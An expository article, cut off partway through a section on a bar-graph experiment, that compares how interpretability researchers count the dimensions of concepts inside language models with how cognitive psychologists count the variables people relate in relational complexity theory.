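# Representational dimensionality and relational complexity of neural network concepts

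## What a model's activations are and what a relation is

Representational dimensionality and relational complexity both measure how complicated a concept is. Representational dimensionality comes from research on neural networks, the systems behind current AI, and counts the numbers a network uses to encode a concept. Relational complexity comes from cognitive psychology and counts the variables a person has to relate at once to think the concept through. Both fields call what they count "dimensions", but a current language model encodes a single word in several thousand numbers, while people seem to manage only about four variables at once.

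A model can produce far more activations for a sentence than the number of things the sentence relates. For example, a language model that processes "Paris is north of Madrid" produces thousands of numbers for each city, while a child who understands the sentence has related only two things.

### Activations and width

A neural network is a long calculation divided into layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, combines them using weights learned in training, and passes on a new list. A language model first splits its text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and gives each token an initial list of numbers. Each layer then revises that list, partly by using information from earlier tokens. The token "Paris" therefore has a different list after each layer.

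Mathematicians call such a list a vector, and each number in it a coordinate. The vector that a layer produces for a given input is an activation, and the number of coordinates in it is the layer's width. A vector specifies a point in a space with one dimension for each coordinate. Two numbers fix a point on a sheet of paper, and three fix a point in a room. Nobody can picture the space in which 7,168 numbers fix a point, but distances and angles there obey the same formulas.

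The figure of 7,168 comes from real models. *Kimi K3*, the model card for a language model from the Chinese company Moonshot, gives an "attention hidden dimension" of 7,168 and a depth of 93 layers. Kimi K3 is open-weight, meaning that anyone may download its 2.8 trillion weights, usually called parameters. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) says the weights were published on 26 July 2026 and describes the model as the largest open-weight release up to that point. *DeepSeek-V4* (DeepSeek-AI, 2026) reports the same width of 7,168 for the larger of its two models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and 4,096 for the smaller, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026) also gives a width of 4,096 for Solar Open, another open model.

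Even within one model, the number of dimensions depends on where one measures it. In most language models, a single running vector for each token passes from layer to layer, and each layer adds its output to it. DeepSeek-V4 keeps four such vectors. Each layer takes in a weighted mixture of the four, which is 7,168 numbers long in the Pro model, and computes an output of the same length. The model then mixes the four vectors and adds the output to each in learned proportions. The layer's width is therefore 7,168, but the stream between layers has 28,672 numbers per token. DeepSeek chose this design to improve the model's performance with little extra computation. The wider stream is not a good reason to think the model's concepts are four times as hard to understand.

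Developers of closed models, which outsiders can use but cannot download, seldom publish widths. Outsiders have to estimate even basic facts such as the number of parameters. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) estimates that number from how much factual knowledge a model displays, but the estimates can be far off. For DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which has 1.6 trillion parameters, it estimated 2.2 trillion for the version that reasons before it answers and 181 billion for the version that does not. Outsiders who want to read activations directly need an open model.

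### A concept as a direction

The model must store what it has learned about Paris in those thousands of numbers. A widely held assumption, the linear representation hypothesis, is that a property corresponds to a direction in activation space. To read the property, one multiplies each coordinate of the activation by a fixed weight and adds the products. The list of weights is the direction, and the calculation is called projection onto it. The total indicates whether the property is present, or how strongly. On this view, a concept is a pattern spread over many coordinates, and a single coordinate alone may reveal very little.

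Geography provides a worked case. Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, collected the names of 39,585 places around the world, including cities, lakes and buildings. They ran each name through the models of the Llama-2 family, which were then recent, and saved the activation at the name's last token in every layer. The largest of these models has 70 billion parameters and a width of 8,192. (It is wider than Kimi K3, which has forty times as many parameters, so width is a poor guide to how much a model holds.)

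The next step was to fit a linear probe, a simple formula that predicts latitude and longitude from the activation. If *A* is the table of activations, with one row per place, and *Y* the table of true coordinates, the probe is the table of weights *W* that makes

‖*Y* − *AW*‖² + *λ*‖*W*‖²

as small as possible. The first term is the prediction error. The second penalises large weights, which matters because a probe with thousands of adjustable weights could otherwise come close to memorising its examples. On places that the fitting had not used, the probe for the 70-billion-parameter model reached an R² of 0.911, on a scale where 1 is perfect prediction and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. A more flexible, nonlinear probe reached 0.926. Reading along straight directions loses very little, then.

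One column of *W* is the direction for latitude. Call it *w*, and let *a* be a city's activation. The projection *w·a* estimates the city's latitude, up to a constant, and the claim that Paris is north of Madrid becomes

*w·a*(Paris) > *w·a*(Madrid).

Computing each side takes thousands of multiplications, but the final step compares just two quantities, which are about 48.9 and 40.4 degrees on the map.

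Gurnee and Tegmark warn that a probe may read information from an activation even if the model never uses it. They add that a probe could predict latitude well even if the model encodes only which country a place is in. The probe could assign every place in France the average latitude of France, and every place in Spain that of Spain. It would then have learned from its own training data that Paris lies north of Madrid, and the model would not encode latitude.

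To test this, Gurnee and Tegmark fitted probes with an entire country left out, then used them to predict the positions of places in that country. They scored each prediction by the share of other places whose predicted positions fell closer to the true spot. In the 70-billion-parameter model, this error rose from 0.071 to 0.164 when the country was left out, against 0.5 for chance. The probe tended to put the missing country on the correct side of the others but get its absolute position wrong. They call this weak evidence that the model itself has something like a map, which seems right, since they concede that a hierarchy of regional categories that ignores national borders could produce the same result. They then looked for individual neurons that respond to location, and concluded from interventions on them that the model does use such features.

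### Relations, variables and arity

The psychological theory of relational complexity takes its definition of a relation from set theory. In *Processing capacity defined by relational complexity*, Halford, Wilson and Phillips (1998) define a relation among *n* things as a subset of the Cartesian product *S*₁ × *S*₂ × … × *S*ₙ, which is the set of all ordered lists formed by taking one member from each of *n* sets. For the relation "north of", both sets contain places, so the product contains every ordered pair of places. The relation consists of the pairs whose first member lies north of the second, so it includes (Paris, Madrid) but not (Madrid, Paris). The pair (Madrid, Paris) is still in the product, which is why people can understand the false statement "Madrid is north of Paris".

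The relation "north of" has two argument places, one for the northern city and one for the southern. Each is a variable because it can take different values. The number of variables is the relation's arity, which here is two. "Paris is north of Madrid" is one instance of the relation, with both variables filled in.

Arity does not depend on how many values a variable can take. The 39,585 places from the probing experiment form about 1.57 billion ordered pairs, and "north of" holds for a little under half of them, but its arity is still two. Arity also does not depend on how much information each filler carries. Halford and colleagues point out that a word chosen from two equally likely alternatives conveys one bit of information and a word chosen from 32 conveys five, yet either word fills one slot.

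A statement about one thing, such as "Paris is large", has an arity of one. Halford and colleagues illustrate higher arities with the choice of a restaurant. If the choice depends only on how much money a person has, the relation is between two variables, money and restaurant. If the importance of the occasion also matters, and matters more when the person has plenty of money than when they have little, the relation has three variables, because money and importance interact and neither determines the choice alone. Hunger may add a fourth variable by making the person extravagant, except when they are really poor. The problem gets harder as the person has to consider more factors together, and this can happen even if the restaurants stay the same.

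The word "dimension" has two meanings here. Halford and colleagues call each argument of a relation a "dimension" because one can plot a relation of arity *n* as a set of points in a space with *n* axes, one for each variable. The plot for "north of" is a flat grid with every place in the world listed along both axes, so Paris is one mark on each axis. In the activation space of Kimi K3, Paris is a point with 7,168 coordinates, and each axis stands for one number in the code for a value rather than for a whole variable. Both uses are legitimate, but "variable" is a less ambiguous name for what the psychologists count.

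### Working memory

People relate variables in working memory, the limited store in which they keep and combine information while they think. Storage and processing are partly separate, which Halford and colleagues illustrate with the mental sum 79 + 86. Working out 9 + 6 is processing, because the person uses both numbers to reach an answer. Remembering the partial result while adding the tens is storage. The theory of relational complexity concerns processing, specifically how many variables can jointly constrain a decision at one time. Phillips (1997), in *Measuring relational complexity in oddity discrimination tasks*, describes this in terms of arity and treats the largest arity that working memory can process as one of the limits on what a mind can do.

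Understanding "Paris is north of Madrid" requires little of this. The reader keeps in mind the two cities and which one fills which place, and can then say which is farther south. Other thoughts require relating variables without particular values. For example, velocity is distance divided by time, and a person who understands how these three variables are related can see that covering the same distance in half the time doubles the velocity, without knowing any actual speeds. A person who had only memorised some examples of speeds could not work this out.

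Halford and colleagues limit their claims to what they call higher cognitive processes, such as reasoning and language comprehension. They treat vision as a specialised system that has a greater capacity but works only on visual input. Someone who glances at a map sees far more than two cities, but may not be able to reason about everything on the map at once.

### Why compare the two counts

A network trained on scientific data may learn regularities that no scientist has described. Some researchers hope to learn from the concepts inside such networks as well as use their predictions. One name for this is "microscope AI", because people use the network as an instrument for studying the world. This works only if people can understand what they find. For example, if a researcher finds a direction in a network's activations and shows that the network uses it to predict which patients will respond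 to a drug, the direction may be useful for prediction immediately. But it adds to medical understanding only if someone can work out what it tracks and how that relates to the outcome, and that reasoning takes place in human working memory.

Whether people can understand a network's concept depends on both the concept and the people, so looking at the network alone can't settle the question. A concept isn't incomprehensible just because the network's vectors contain many numbers. People understand "north of", even though the network's code for each city contains thousands of numbers. Nor does a short description guarantee that people can understand a concept, because a single direction or a two-word label may stand for a relation among more variables than anyone can consider together.

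## Counting the dimensions of a model's representation

Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, has a width of 4,096. Its designers chose this number before training, so it measures how many dimensions are available for concepts. Researchers use several other counts to measure how many dimensions one concept uses, and these can range from 1 to 4,096 for the same concept in the same layer.

### Span and effective dimension

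A researcher might collect the activations of one layer for many inputs. The span of these activations is the smallest flat space that contains them all, which could be a line, a plane or a higher-dimensional equivalent. Its dimension is the number of independent directions in which the activations differ from their average. For example, points along a straight wire span one dimension, even though the wire is in a three-dimensional room. A sample of 1,000 activations can span at most 999 dimensions, however wide the layer is.

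Span treats a direction with barely any variation the same as a direction with a great deal, so a trace of noise in every direction raises it to the full width. Effective dimension avoids this by weighting directions by how much the activations vary along them. The first step is to find the principal axes. The first axis is the direction of greatest variance, the second is the direction of greatest remaining variance at right angles to the first, and so on. If the variances along the *d* axes are *λ*₁, …, *λ*_d, the participation ratio is

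PR = (*λ*₁ + … + *λ*_d)² / (*λ*₁² + … + *λ*_d²).

When *k* of the variances are equal and the others are zero, the formula gives exactly *k*.

A layer of width 4,096 might have ten variances of 1 and 4,086 variances of 0.001. The variances add up to 14.086, the square of which is about 198.4, and their squares add up to about 10.004. The participation ratio is therefore about 19.8, while the span has 4,096 dimensions. Only ten directions stand out, but the ratio is nearly twice that because the thousands of tiny variances together add 4.086 to the first sum and almost nothing to the second. The participation ratio measures how evenly the variance is spread, so a value of 20 does not mean that a layer has twenty important directions.

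Noise causes the same problem in real measurements. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) analyses activations that are each averaged over a limited number of contexts. The leftover noise is about equally strong in all directions, so it pushes the participation ratio up towards the width. Limited sampling also exaggerates the differences between large and small variances, which pushes the ratio down. These two errors need not cancel. The paper therefore splits the contexts into two halves and computes the ratio from what the halves have in common, since they do not share their noise. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples*, also found a large bias in small samples. They derived a corrected estimator and reported that its results, including those for a large language model, do not change with sample size. Without correction,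 ratios from samples of different sizes are hard to compare.

### Intrinsic dimension

Span and participation ratio both count straight directions, so they overcount the dimensions of a curved shape. Points spaced evenly around a circle have a span of 2 and a participation ratio of 2, but one number, the angle, is enough to locate any of them, so the circle's intrinsic dimension is 1.

Nobody knows in advance what shape a model's activations form. *Estimating the intrinsic dimension of datasets by a minimal neighborhood information* (Facco, d'Errico and colleagues, 2017) introduced an estimator that needs only the distances from each point to its two nearest neighbours. It relies on the fact that the volume within a distance *r* of a point on a *d*-dimensional shape grows as *r*^d.

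Let *r*₁ and *r*₂ be the distances from a point to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. The ball that reaches the first neighbour has volume *ωr*₁^d, where *ω* is the volume of a *d*-dimensional ball of radius 1. The shell between the two neighbours has volume *ω*(*r*₂^d − *r*₁^d). If the density of points is constant over this small region, the two volumes are independent and follow the same exponential distribution, whose average is one divided by the density. Let *R* be the shell's volume divided by the ball's. The unknown density cancels out, and the probability that *R* exceeds any value *x* ≥ 0 is 1/(1 + *x*).

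The constant *ω* cancels too, so *R* = *μ*^d − 1, where *μ* = *r*₂/*r*₁. It follows that

P(*μ* > *m*) = *m*^(−d), and so *d* = −log P(*μ* > *m*) / log *m*.

On a curve, a point's second-nearest neighbour is more than twice as far away as its nearest in half of all cases. On a surface this happens in a quarter of cases, and on a ten-dimensional shape in about one case in a thousand. In high dimensions the two distances are almost equal.

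To estimate *d*, a researcher computes *μ* for every activation, sorts the values, and plots −log of the fraction of larger values against log *μ*. The slope of a straight line fitted through the origin is the estimate. Facco and colleagues leave out the largest 10% of the ratios because a few outliers can change the slope. In tests with 2,500 points each, and with all points included, the estimate was 14.09 for a 14-dimensional cube and 2.01 for a "Swiss roll", a flat sheet rolled up in three dimensions. For a 20-dimensional dataset with many extreme values, dropping the top tenth changed the estimate from 6.05 to 22.16.

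The estimated dimension also depends on scale. Facco and colleagues scattered up to 50,000 points on a plane and added faint noise in 20 other directions. The estimate was 2 with about 1,000 points but rose with more, because neighbours were then so close that the noise made up much of the distance between them. They recommend repeating the estimate on samples of different sizes and looking for a range over which it is stable.

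### Estimates across the layers of language models

Ansuini and colleagues applied this estimator to image networks in 2019, and Valeriani and colleagues studied transformers, the type of network behind language models, in 2023. In such studies, the estimate usually rises over the early layers and falls over the later ones.

Joshi, Bhatt and Modi (2025), in *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models*, found the same hump in 28 open-weight language models. They gave the models multiple-choice questions and measured activations at the last token, where the model produces its answer. They estimated dimension with the two-nearest-neighbour method and two related methods that use more distant neighbours. In most models, dimension peaked near the layer where a confident answer first emerged. They take this to mean that a model first expands its representation of the question and then compresses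 it towards a decision.

*Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) describes a different pattern in the early layers, with estimates typically inflated in shallow layers and tending to collapse in deep ones. It sampled tokens from running text in GPT-2 medium, a small older model, instead of taking the last token of a question. It also used an estimator based on more neighbours, reasoning that the two-neighbour version varies too much in high dimensions. Joshi and colleagues also used that estimator, so the choice of tokens is a more likely reason for the disagreement. If so, a layer's measured dimension depends partly on the text sampled.

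Schulte and Rügamer (2026), in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, doubt that these estimates track intrinsic dimension at all. They ran 10,000 prompts from Wikipedia text through Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Pythia-6.9B, all of width 4,096, and too saw the estimates rise in the early layers. But on artificial data of known dimension, the estimators gave values that were too low, and the shortfall grew drastically as the true dimension increased. Earlier researchers had often treated the estimates as lower bounds and compared only how they rose and fell.

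Schulte and Rügamer argue that even the rise and fall is misleading. The layers of most networks are Lipschitz maps, meaning that they can stretch the distance between two points by at most some fixed factor. A map of this kind can flatten a surface into a line but cannot spread a line out into a surface. True intrinsic dimension therefore cannot rise from one layer to the next, yet the estimates do. (The attention step in transformers meets the condition only for inputs of limited size.)

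The argument is most direct for image networks, where each layer's whole output is a function of the previous layer's. In a language model, the activation at the last token also depends on the activations at earlier tokens, so its dimension could in principle grow as it takes in information from them. Schulte and Rügamer have a second argument for language models. The possible prompts form an endless list, so the possible activations are separate points, and their intrinsic dimension is strictly zero in every layer.

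A dimension of zero is not a useful description of a language model, and the hump in the estimates is too consistent to be an accident. Schulte and Rügamer trace the hump to the distances between activations. In early layers the activations for different prompts move apart, and the distances to near and far neighbours grow by similar amounts. The ratios of far to near distances therefore shrink towards 1, and the formula gives a higher dimension. The estimates also rise and fall with a measure of how widely the variance is spread over the principal axes. The participation ratio summarises the same property, so it seems best to read the published curves as evidence about spread, and they are poor evidence about how many coordinates it takes to locate a concept.

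### Superposition

The counts so far describe a cloud of activations as a whole. Another count is the number of features the layer holds, where a feature is a direction or small subspace in which the activations track some property of the input. If every feature needed a direction at right angles to all the others, a layer of width 4,096 could hold at most 4,096 features.

Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, showed in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) how a network can exceed this limit. Their small network takes a list *x* of *n* feature values, compresses it into *m* numbers, where *m* is smaller than *n*, and tries to restore the original:

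*h* = *Wx*, then *y* = ReLU(*W*ᵀ*h* + *b*).

Each column of *W* is the direction the network assigns to one feature, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. When most feature values are zero most of the time, training produces more than *m* directions, which overlap slightly. This arrangement is called superposition. The overlap causes interference, in which one feature makes another appear weakly active, but a negative *b* together with the ReLU can remove small amounts of this interference.

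A layer can store a very large number of features if their activity is sparse, meaning that few of them are active together. Two random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions overlap by about 1/√4,096, or 1/64. Projecting an activation onto one feature's direction therefore picks up about 1/64 of the strength of each other active feature, with random signs. If 50 others are active at full strength, their combined interference is about √50/64, or 0.11, against a signal of 1. If 4,096 others are active, the interference is about as strong as the signal.

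The number of features stored and the number active at once are therefore separate counts. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) defines both exactly in a version of the same toy model. A feature counts as stored if its direction has an appreciable length, and superposition begins when the number of stored features exceeds the model's width. A feature is active if it is switched on for a given input, and the number active at once is on average far below the total.

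*Toy Models of Superposition* also assigns each feature a fraction of a dimension:

*D*ᵢ = ‖*W*ᵢ‖² / Σⱼ(*Ŵ*ᵢ·*W*ⱼ)²,

where *W*ᵢ is the feature's direction and *Ŵ*ᵢ is the same direction scaled to length 1. A feature at right angles to all the others gets a whole dimension. Two features of equal length that point opposite ways along one line get half each, and five spaced evenly around a plane get two-fifths each. When the network packs its features efficiently, the fractions add up to the width. They measure how much of the space a feature has to itself, whereas each feature in this model is a single direction and has a dimension of 1.

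### How sparse autoencoders recover features

In a real model nobody knows the features beforehand. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to find them by rewriting each activation as a sum of a few vectors from a large dictionary. It first multiplies the activation *x* by a matrix *E*, which turns it into a much longer list of numbers, and sets the negative ones to zero. It then multiplies by a second matrix, *D*, whose columns are the dictionary's vectors. Training adjusts both matrices to minimise, over many activations,

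‖*x* − *D*·ReLU(*Ex*)‖² + *λ* × (the number of non-zero entries in ReLU(*Ex*)).

The first term penalises a poor reconstruction and the second penalises using many features. Training needs a smooth substitute for the second term because a count changes in jumps. The researcher then looks at which texts activate each dictionary vector and tries to label it, though the label may not explain anything.

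The number of active features is easy to find by counting the non-zero entries, but it depends partly on researchers' choices. A higher *λ* makes the autoencoder use fewer features for the same activation, and researchers also choose the size of the dictionary. The count therefore describes one way to decompose the activation, and the model's own computation may not divide it the same way.

### The weekday circle

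Some features may need more than one direction. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) define a feature's dimension as the number of coordinates in its value, and they count a feature as truly multi-dimensional only if it does not break down into simpler ones. A feature breaks down if some rotation and shift of its coordinates splits them into two statistically independent parts, as might be the case for latitude and longitude. It also breaks down if its parts are never active together, as with a separate direction for each breed of dog. A circle does not break down in either way. A point's horizontal position on the circle determines its vertical position, apart from the sign, so the two coordinates are not independent.

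A sparse autoencoder tends to split such a feature across many dictionary vectors. Two vectors could cover the plane of a circle, but both would have to be active almost everywhere on it, so the sparsity penalty favours many vectors spaced around the circle, with only one or a few active at any point. Engels and colleagues therefore grouped dictionary vectors that pointed in similar directions and rebuilt the activations from one group at a time. In GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, the activations rebuilt from one group had the days of the week in calendar order around a circle. They then changed the position on the circle inside Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B and found that both models use this position for calendar arithmetic.

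In Mistral 7B, the circle representing the weekday concept has an intrinsic dimension of 1 and a span of 2 within a width of 4,096. But Engels and colleagues note that the circle's radius varies with a third direction, a kind of intensity, so the full shape is perhaps a cone, which has an intrinsic dimension of 2 and a span of 3.

It is also unclear whether the model uses the circle as a continuous ring or only as seven separate points. Engels and colleagues found that "very early on Monday" shifts the activation towards Sunday and "very late" shifts it towards Tuesday, which suggested that the model represents time continuously. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested this in Llama-3.1-8B and two other models. In Llama, they moved the activation around the ring in equal steps at layer 2 and measured the effect at layer 28. Steps near a weekday had little effect,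 while steps between weekdays had a large one, as one would expect if the model represented the weekdays as seven separate states.

They found nothing that filled the gaps between neighbouring days on the ring. Adding a clock time moved the activation by at most 6.3 degrees around the ring, where neighbouring days are at least 44 degrees apart, and phrases about the weather moved it about as much. Pushing the activation halfway to the next day shifted the hour the model predicted by less than 0.02 hours, while a push of the same size in a direction outside the weekday plane shifted it by one to two hours. Prompts that expressed uncertainty between two days, such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday", moved activations towards the centre of the ring, along the line for one of the two days.

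Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that weekdays are inherently discrete, so a concept such as colour might behave differently. They also found that the model's tendency to output weekday names accounts for a substantial part, but not all, of the step pattern. Still, their results suggest that the intrinsic dimension of 1 belongs to the curve researchers draw through the seven points, which have an intrinsic dimension of 0 on their own. An estimate from raw activations would probably give neither number, because in natural text the preceding words shift all seven points together.

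### The curve for line length

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026; first published by Anthropic in October 2025) examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks in text wrapped at a fixed width. The model must predict a break when the next word will not fit. It receives only tokens, so it has to keep track of how many characters the line already contains. This count has many more values than the days of the week, and the model has to tell neighbouring values apart.

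For each count from 1 to 150, Gurnee and colleagues averaged the model's activations after layer 2. The 150 averages lay along a twisting curve, and six principal axes captured 95% of their variance. The representation of the count therefore has an intrinsic dimension of 1 and a span of about 6. A relative of the sparse autoencoder produced a dictionary of 10 million features, ten of which tracked the count, each active over its own range. Two or three were active at a time, and interpolating between them reproduced the curve well.

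Gurnee and colleagues also checked that the model uses the curve. When they erased the six-dimensional subspace, predictions got much worse only where the next token was a line break. When they replaced the average activation for one count with the average for another inside that subspace, they could change whether the model broke the line.

A linear probe, of the kind that Gurnee and Tegmark used for latitude, predicted the count with an R² of 0.985 after layer 1. So a probe can read a quantity accurately along one straight direction even when the model stores it on a curve through six dimensions. The curve can keep 150 values well apart with activations of similar size, whereas on a straight line the values would either need activations of hugely different sizes or sit too close together to distinguish. The model can also rotate the curve to compare two numbers. To detect the end of a line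 of text, it rotates the curve for the character count to align it with a similar curve for the line's width, and the match is strongest when the count is slightly below the width. If both numbers lay on straight lines, the same operation would only multiply them, and the product would grow steadily without marking any boundary.

The final decision, whether to break the line, depends on three variables: the number of characters so far, the width of the line and the length of the next word. Gurnee and colleagues found a single feature, one direction, that becomes active when the next word would run past the end of the line. The character count alone takes up six dimensions. Neither of these numbers measures arity, the number of variables that a concept relates, and neither do the model's width, effective dimension, intrinsic dimension or the number of active features.

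## Relational complexity and how many variables people can relate at once

A typist deciding whether the next word fits on a line needs the same three facts as Claude 3.5 Haiku, but she can use them in stages. If the line is 80 characters wide and she has typed 74, she subtracts to find that six remain, then compares six with the length of the word. The theory of relational complexity rates a task like this by its hardest stage, and the psychologists who proposed it concluded that people can relate about four variables in one stage. However, their experiments do not all count variables in the same way, so the figure of four is not directly comparable across papers.

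### Counting the variables in a single step

Halford and colleagues define the complexity of a mental process as the number of interacting variables that a person must represent at the same time to carry it out. People can often do a task in several ways, so a task's relational complexity is the complexity of the hardest step in the least demanding strategy they have for it. The typist's subtraction relates three variables (the width, the characters typed and the room left), and her comparison also relates three (the room left, the length of the word and the answer). Her task therefore has a relational complexity of three, even though the complete rule for breaking lines relates four variables (the width, the characters typed, the length of the word and the answer).

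A relation is unary, binary, ternary or quaternary if it has one, two, three or four variables, so "large" is unary and "north of" is binary. Addition is ternary because it relates two numbers to their sum, and so is a love triangle, in which two people love a third. Proportion is quaternary because each number depends on the other three. If someone doubles the 4 in 4/8 = 12/24, they can make the ratios equal again by doubling the 8, doubling the 12 or halving the 24. People who understand a relation can usually work out any one of its variables from the others. For example, someone who has learned that 3 + 2 = 5 can also work out what to add to 3 to make 5, though perhaps less quickly.

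These counts include the outcome. Addition, for example, relates three variables, the two numbers being added and their sum. In general, a quantity that depends on *n* others belongs to a relation among *n* + 1 variables.

Relational complexity differs from the number of items a person stores. In *Relational Complexity Metric Is Effective* (1998), a reply to psychologists' commentaries on their theory, Halford and colleagues treat a remembered string of digits as a set of pairs, each joining a position to a digit. The string is a binary relation whether it has four digits or nine. A longer string may strain memory, but the person never has to relate the digits to one another. Relational complexity also differs from the number of steps in a task, since counting the peas in a box takes many steps, each of them easy. It does not depend on how much information each filler carries either, as the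 example of words chosen from two or 32 alternatives showed.

Some psychologists had measured the difficulty of an equation by its number of symbols. Halford and colleagues answer with two sets of equations in which a person must find *x*:

- *x* + 4 = 7, *x* + 3 = 7, *x* + 4 = 8, *x* + 3 = 8
- *x* + 1 = 7, *x* + 1 = 8, *x* + 1 = 5, *x* + 1 = 6

Every equation has five symbols. In the top row, the number added, the total and *x* all vary, which makes three variables. In the bottom row, the number added is always 1, so only the total and *x* vary, and a person can find *x* by subtracting 1 from the total. Halford and colleagues expect people to find the bottom row easier, but this is an intuition, and they report no data.

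### The reduction test

Counting a relation's arguments (its arity) can overstate its complexity, because some relations are just simpler ones joined together. In the reduction test for such cases, a researcher writes the relation as a table, splits it into smaller tables, and rejoins them wherever they share an entry. If this restores exactly the original rows, the smaller tables contain all the information. The relation's effective complexity is the smallest arity to which it can be reduced in this way.

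Halford and colleagues begin with three facts. John played tennis at the school, John played soccer at the park, and Mark played soccer at the park. Each fact has a person, a game and a place, so the relation seems to be ternary, but its effective complexity is two because the game determines the place, whoever is playing. Two binary tables can therefore hold the same information. One lists who played what (John tennis, John soccer, Mark soccer), and the other lists where each game took place (tennis at the school, soccer at the park). Joining the tables by game gives back the three original facts and nothing else.

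They then add a fourth fact, that Mark played soccer at the school. The table of people and games stays the same, while the table of games and places gains the pair "soccer, school". Joining the two now gives five rows:

| Person | Game | Place | One of the four facts? |
|---|---|---|---|
| John | tennis | school | yes |
| John | soccer | park | yes |
| John | soccer | school | **no** |
| Mark | soccer | park | yes |
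| Mark | soccer | school | yes |

The middle row is false. The tables show that John played soccer and that somebody played soccer at the school, but not that this person was Mark. Splitting the facts by person or by place also produces false rows. Even using all three possible two-column tables together doesn't rule out the false row, because every pair in it is correct: John played soccer, soccer took place at the school, and John played something at the school. The effective complexity has risen to three because where a soccer game can take place now depends on who is playing, so the person, the game and the place are all needed.

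The test applies to a whole set of facts and is of little use for a single sentence. Halford and colleagues had used "John played cricket at the oval on Sunday" to illustrate four slots, and the psychologist Juan Pascual-Leone took the sentence to have an effective complexity of four. Halford and colleagues replied that one such instance is a list, and that its effective complexity is indeterminate.

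The same test applies to patterns of inference. If Bob is taller than Tom and Tom is taller than Peter, then Bob is taller than Peter. This transitive inference appears to involve only the binary relation "taller than". Halford and colleagues take four people, *a* to *d*, in order of height, and list the valid inferences in a table with columns for the first premise, the second premise and the conclusion. When they split the table at the second premise and rejoin it, one of the new rows concludes that *a* is taller than *d* from the premises that *b* is taller than *c* and *c* is taller than *d*. Neither premise mentions *a*, so the conclusion does not follow from them. The inference therefore relates three things, each a comparison of two people.

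Someone could get round the test by naming each event, such as JTS for "John played tennis at the school", and using a two-column table to pair JTS with John, with tennis and with the school. The four facts become twelve pairs, and no information is lost. The same method turns a relation of any arity into binary ones. Halford and colleagues reply that people have to process the player, the game and the place together to assign the name. A code that named only the combination of John and tennis would not distinguish tennis at the school from tennis at the park. They add that people are unlikely to have suitable names ready for a new task.

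This reply concedes the mathematical point and relies on a claim about human learning. That seems reasonable, since the theory is about people, but it means effective complexity depends on the symbols a person already has. Given the same facts, someone who has learned a name for each event may have less to relate at once than someone who hasn't.

### Velocity, chunking and segmentation

A person who thinks of velocity as distance divided by time relates three variables, but a speedometer shows velocity as one variable, the position of a needle. A reading of 60 km/h stands for 60 kilometres in one hour, 120 kilometres in two hours and every other pair with the same ratio. The reading is enough for a driver to obey a speed limit, but the driver has to return to all three variables to work out how velocity changes when the distance grows and the time shrinks.

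Halford and colleagues call the move from three variables to one conceptual chunking. A chunk acts as a single item and can enter into further relations, but a person cannot access the relations inside it until they unpack it. Acceleration is the difference between two velocities divided by the time between them, so it relates four variables if each velocity is a chunk. Force is mass times acceleration, which relates three variables if acceleration is a chunk. Without chunks, the same formula relates seven variables: force, mass, two distances, the two times taken to cover them, and the time between the two velocity measurements. A physics student who uses chunks can learn all this without relating more than four variables at once. Chunking takes practice, so experimenters who want to prevent it use combinations that people have not met before.

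The typist uses segmentation, which means splitting a task into steps. This works well when people know how to divide the task. Halford and colleagues use a puzzle from the psychologist John Sweller to show what happens when they don't. If five days after the day before yesterday is Friday, what day is tomorrow? With Sunday as day 1 and tomorrow as *x*, the puzzle becomes *x* + 5 − 2 − 1 = 6, which most adults can solve in easy steps to get 4, or Wednesday. The version in words is much harder, although it has the same structure. According to Halford and colleagues, the load comes from planning, because a person must understand how the days relate before choosing the first step.

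People who can neither chunk nor segment a task may fall back on a simpler version of it. Halford and colleagues compare them to a researcher who runs an experiment on three interacting factors and analyses only two at a time. Most of the conclusions would be right, but the researcher would miss any effect that depended on all three factors together.

### Where the figure of four comes from

In 1998 the case for a limit of four variables rested largely on studies of memory and attention. George Miller had suggested in 1956 that people can handle about seven chunks, and later researchers lowered the estimate. Donald Broadbent found in 1975 that people tend to recall items in groups of about three. In a 1984 study of visual scanning, Fisher found that people usually processed four items in parallel, with a range of three to five. Halford, Maybery and Bain estimated in 1988 that four or five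 items of information are active at a time. Halford and colleagues then argued that chunks and variables are similar because each is an independent unit that can carry any amount of information. If people can process about four chunks in parallel, they should be able to relate about four variables.

That step is open to question because storage and processing are partly separate. A limit on how many items people can keep active does not by itself show how many they can relate.

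Halford and colleagues therefore also asked 30 academic staff and graduate students with experience of interpreting statistical interactions to name the most complex interaction they could interpret clearly and with confidence. In a statistical interaction, the effect of one factor depends on the others. Ten respondents said two-way, fourteen said three-way and six said four-way. Halford and colleagues counted a three-way interaction as four variables because it relates three factors to an outcome, so these answers correspond to three, four and five variables. The poll measures only what people believe they can do, and a third of this experienced group put their limit below four variables. Halford and colleagues attribute the spread of answers to the imprecision of the question and call the limit a soft one. Neural-network models of how a mind could store relations also predicted a gradual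 decline.

### The bar-graph experiment

In *How many variables can humans process?* (2005), Halford, Rosemary Baker, Julie McCredden and John Bain then tested how well people could interpret interactions shown in bar graphs. Kruglinski (2005) describes one of the graphs in *Juggling Info*, a short report for the magazine *Discover*. It showed that people generally preferred chocolate cake to carrot cake, but that the strength of this preference changed with icing, freezing and whether the cake was fat-free.

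Suppose people rate chocolate cake three points above carrot cake when both have icing, but only one point above it when neither does. Flavour and icing then have a two-way interaction of two points, the difference between those differences. If this interaction is larger for fresh cakes than for frozen ones, there is a three-way interaction. If the size of the three-way interaction depends on whether the cakes are fat-free, there is a four-way interaction. Interactions are a good test of how many variables people can relate at once because each factor alters the effect of the others, so people can't interpret the pattern properly by taking the factors one at a time.

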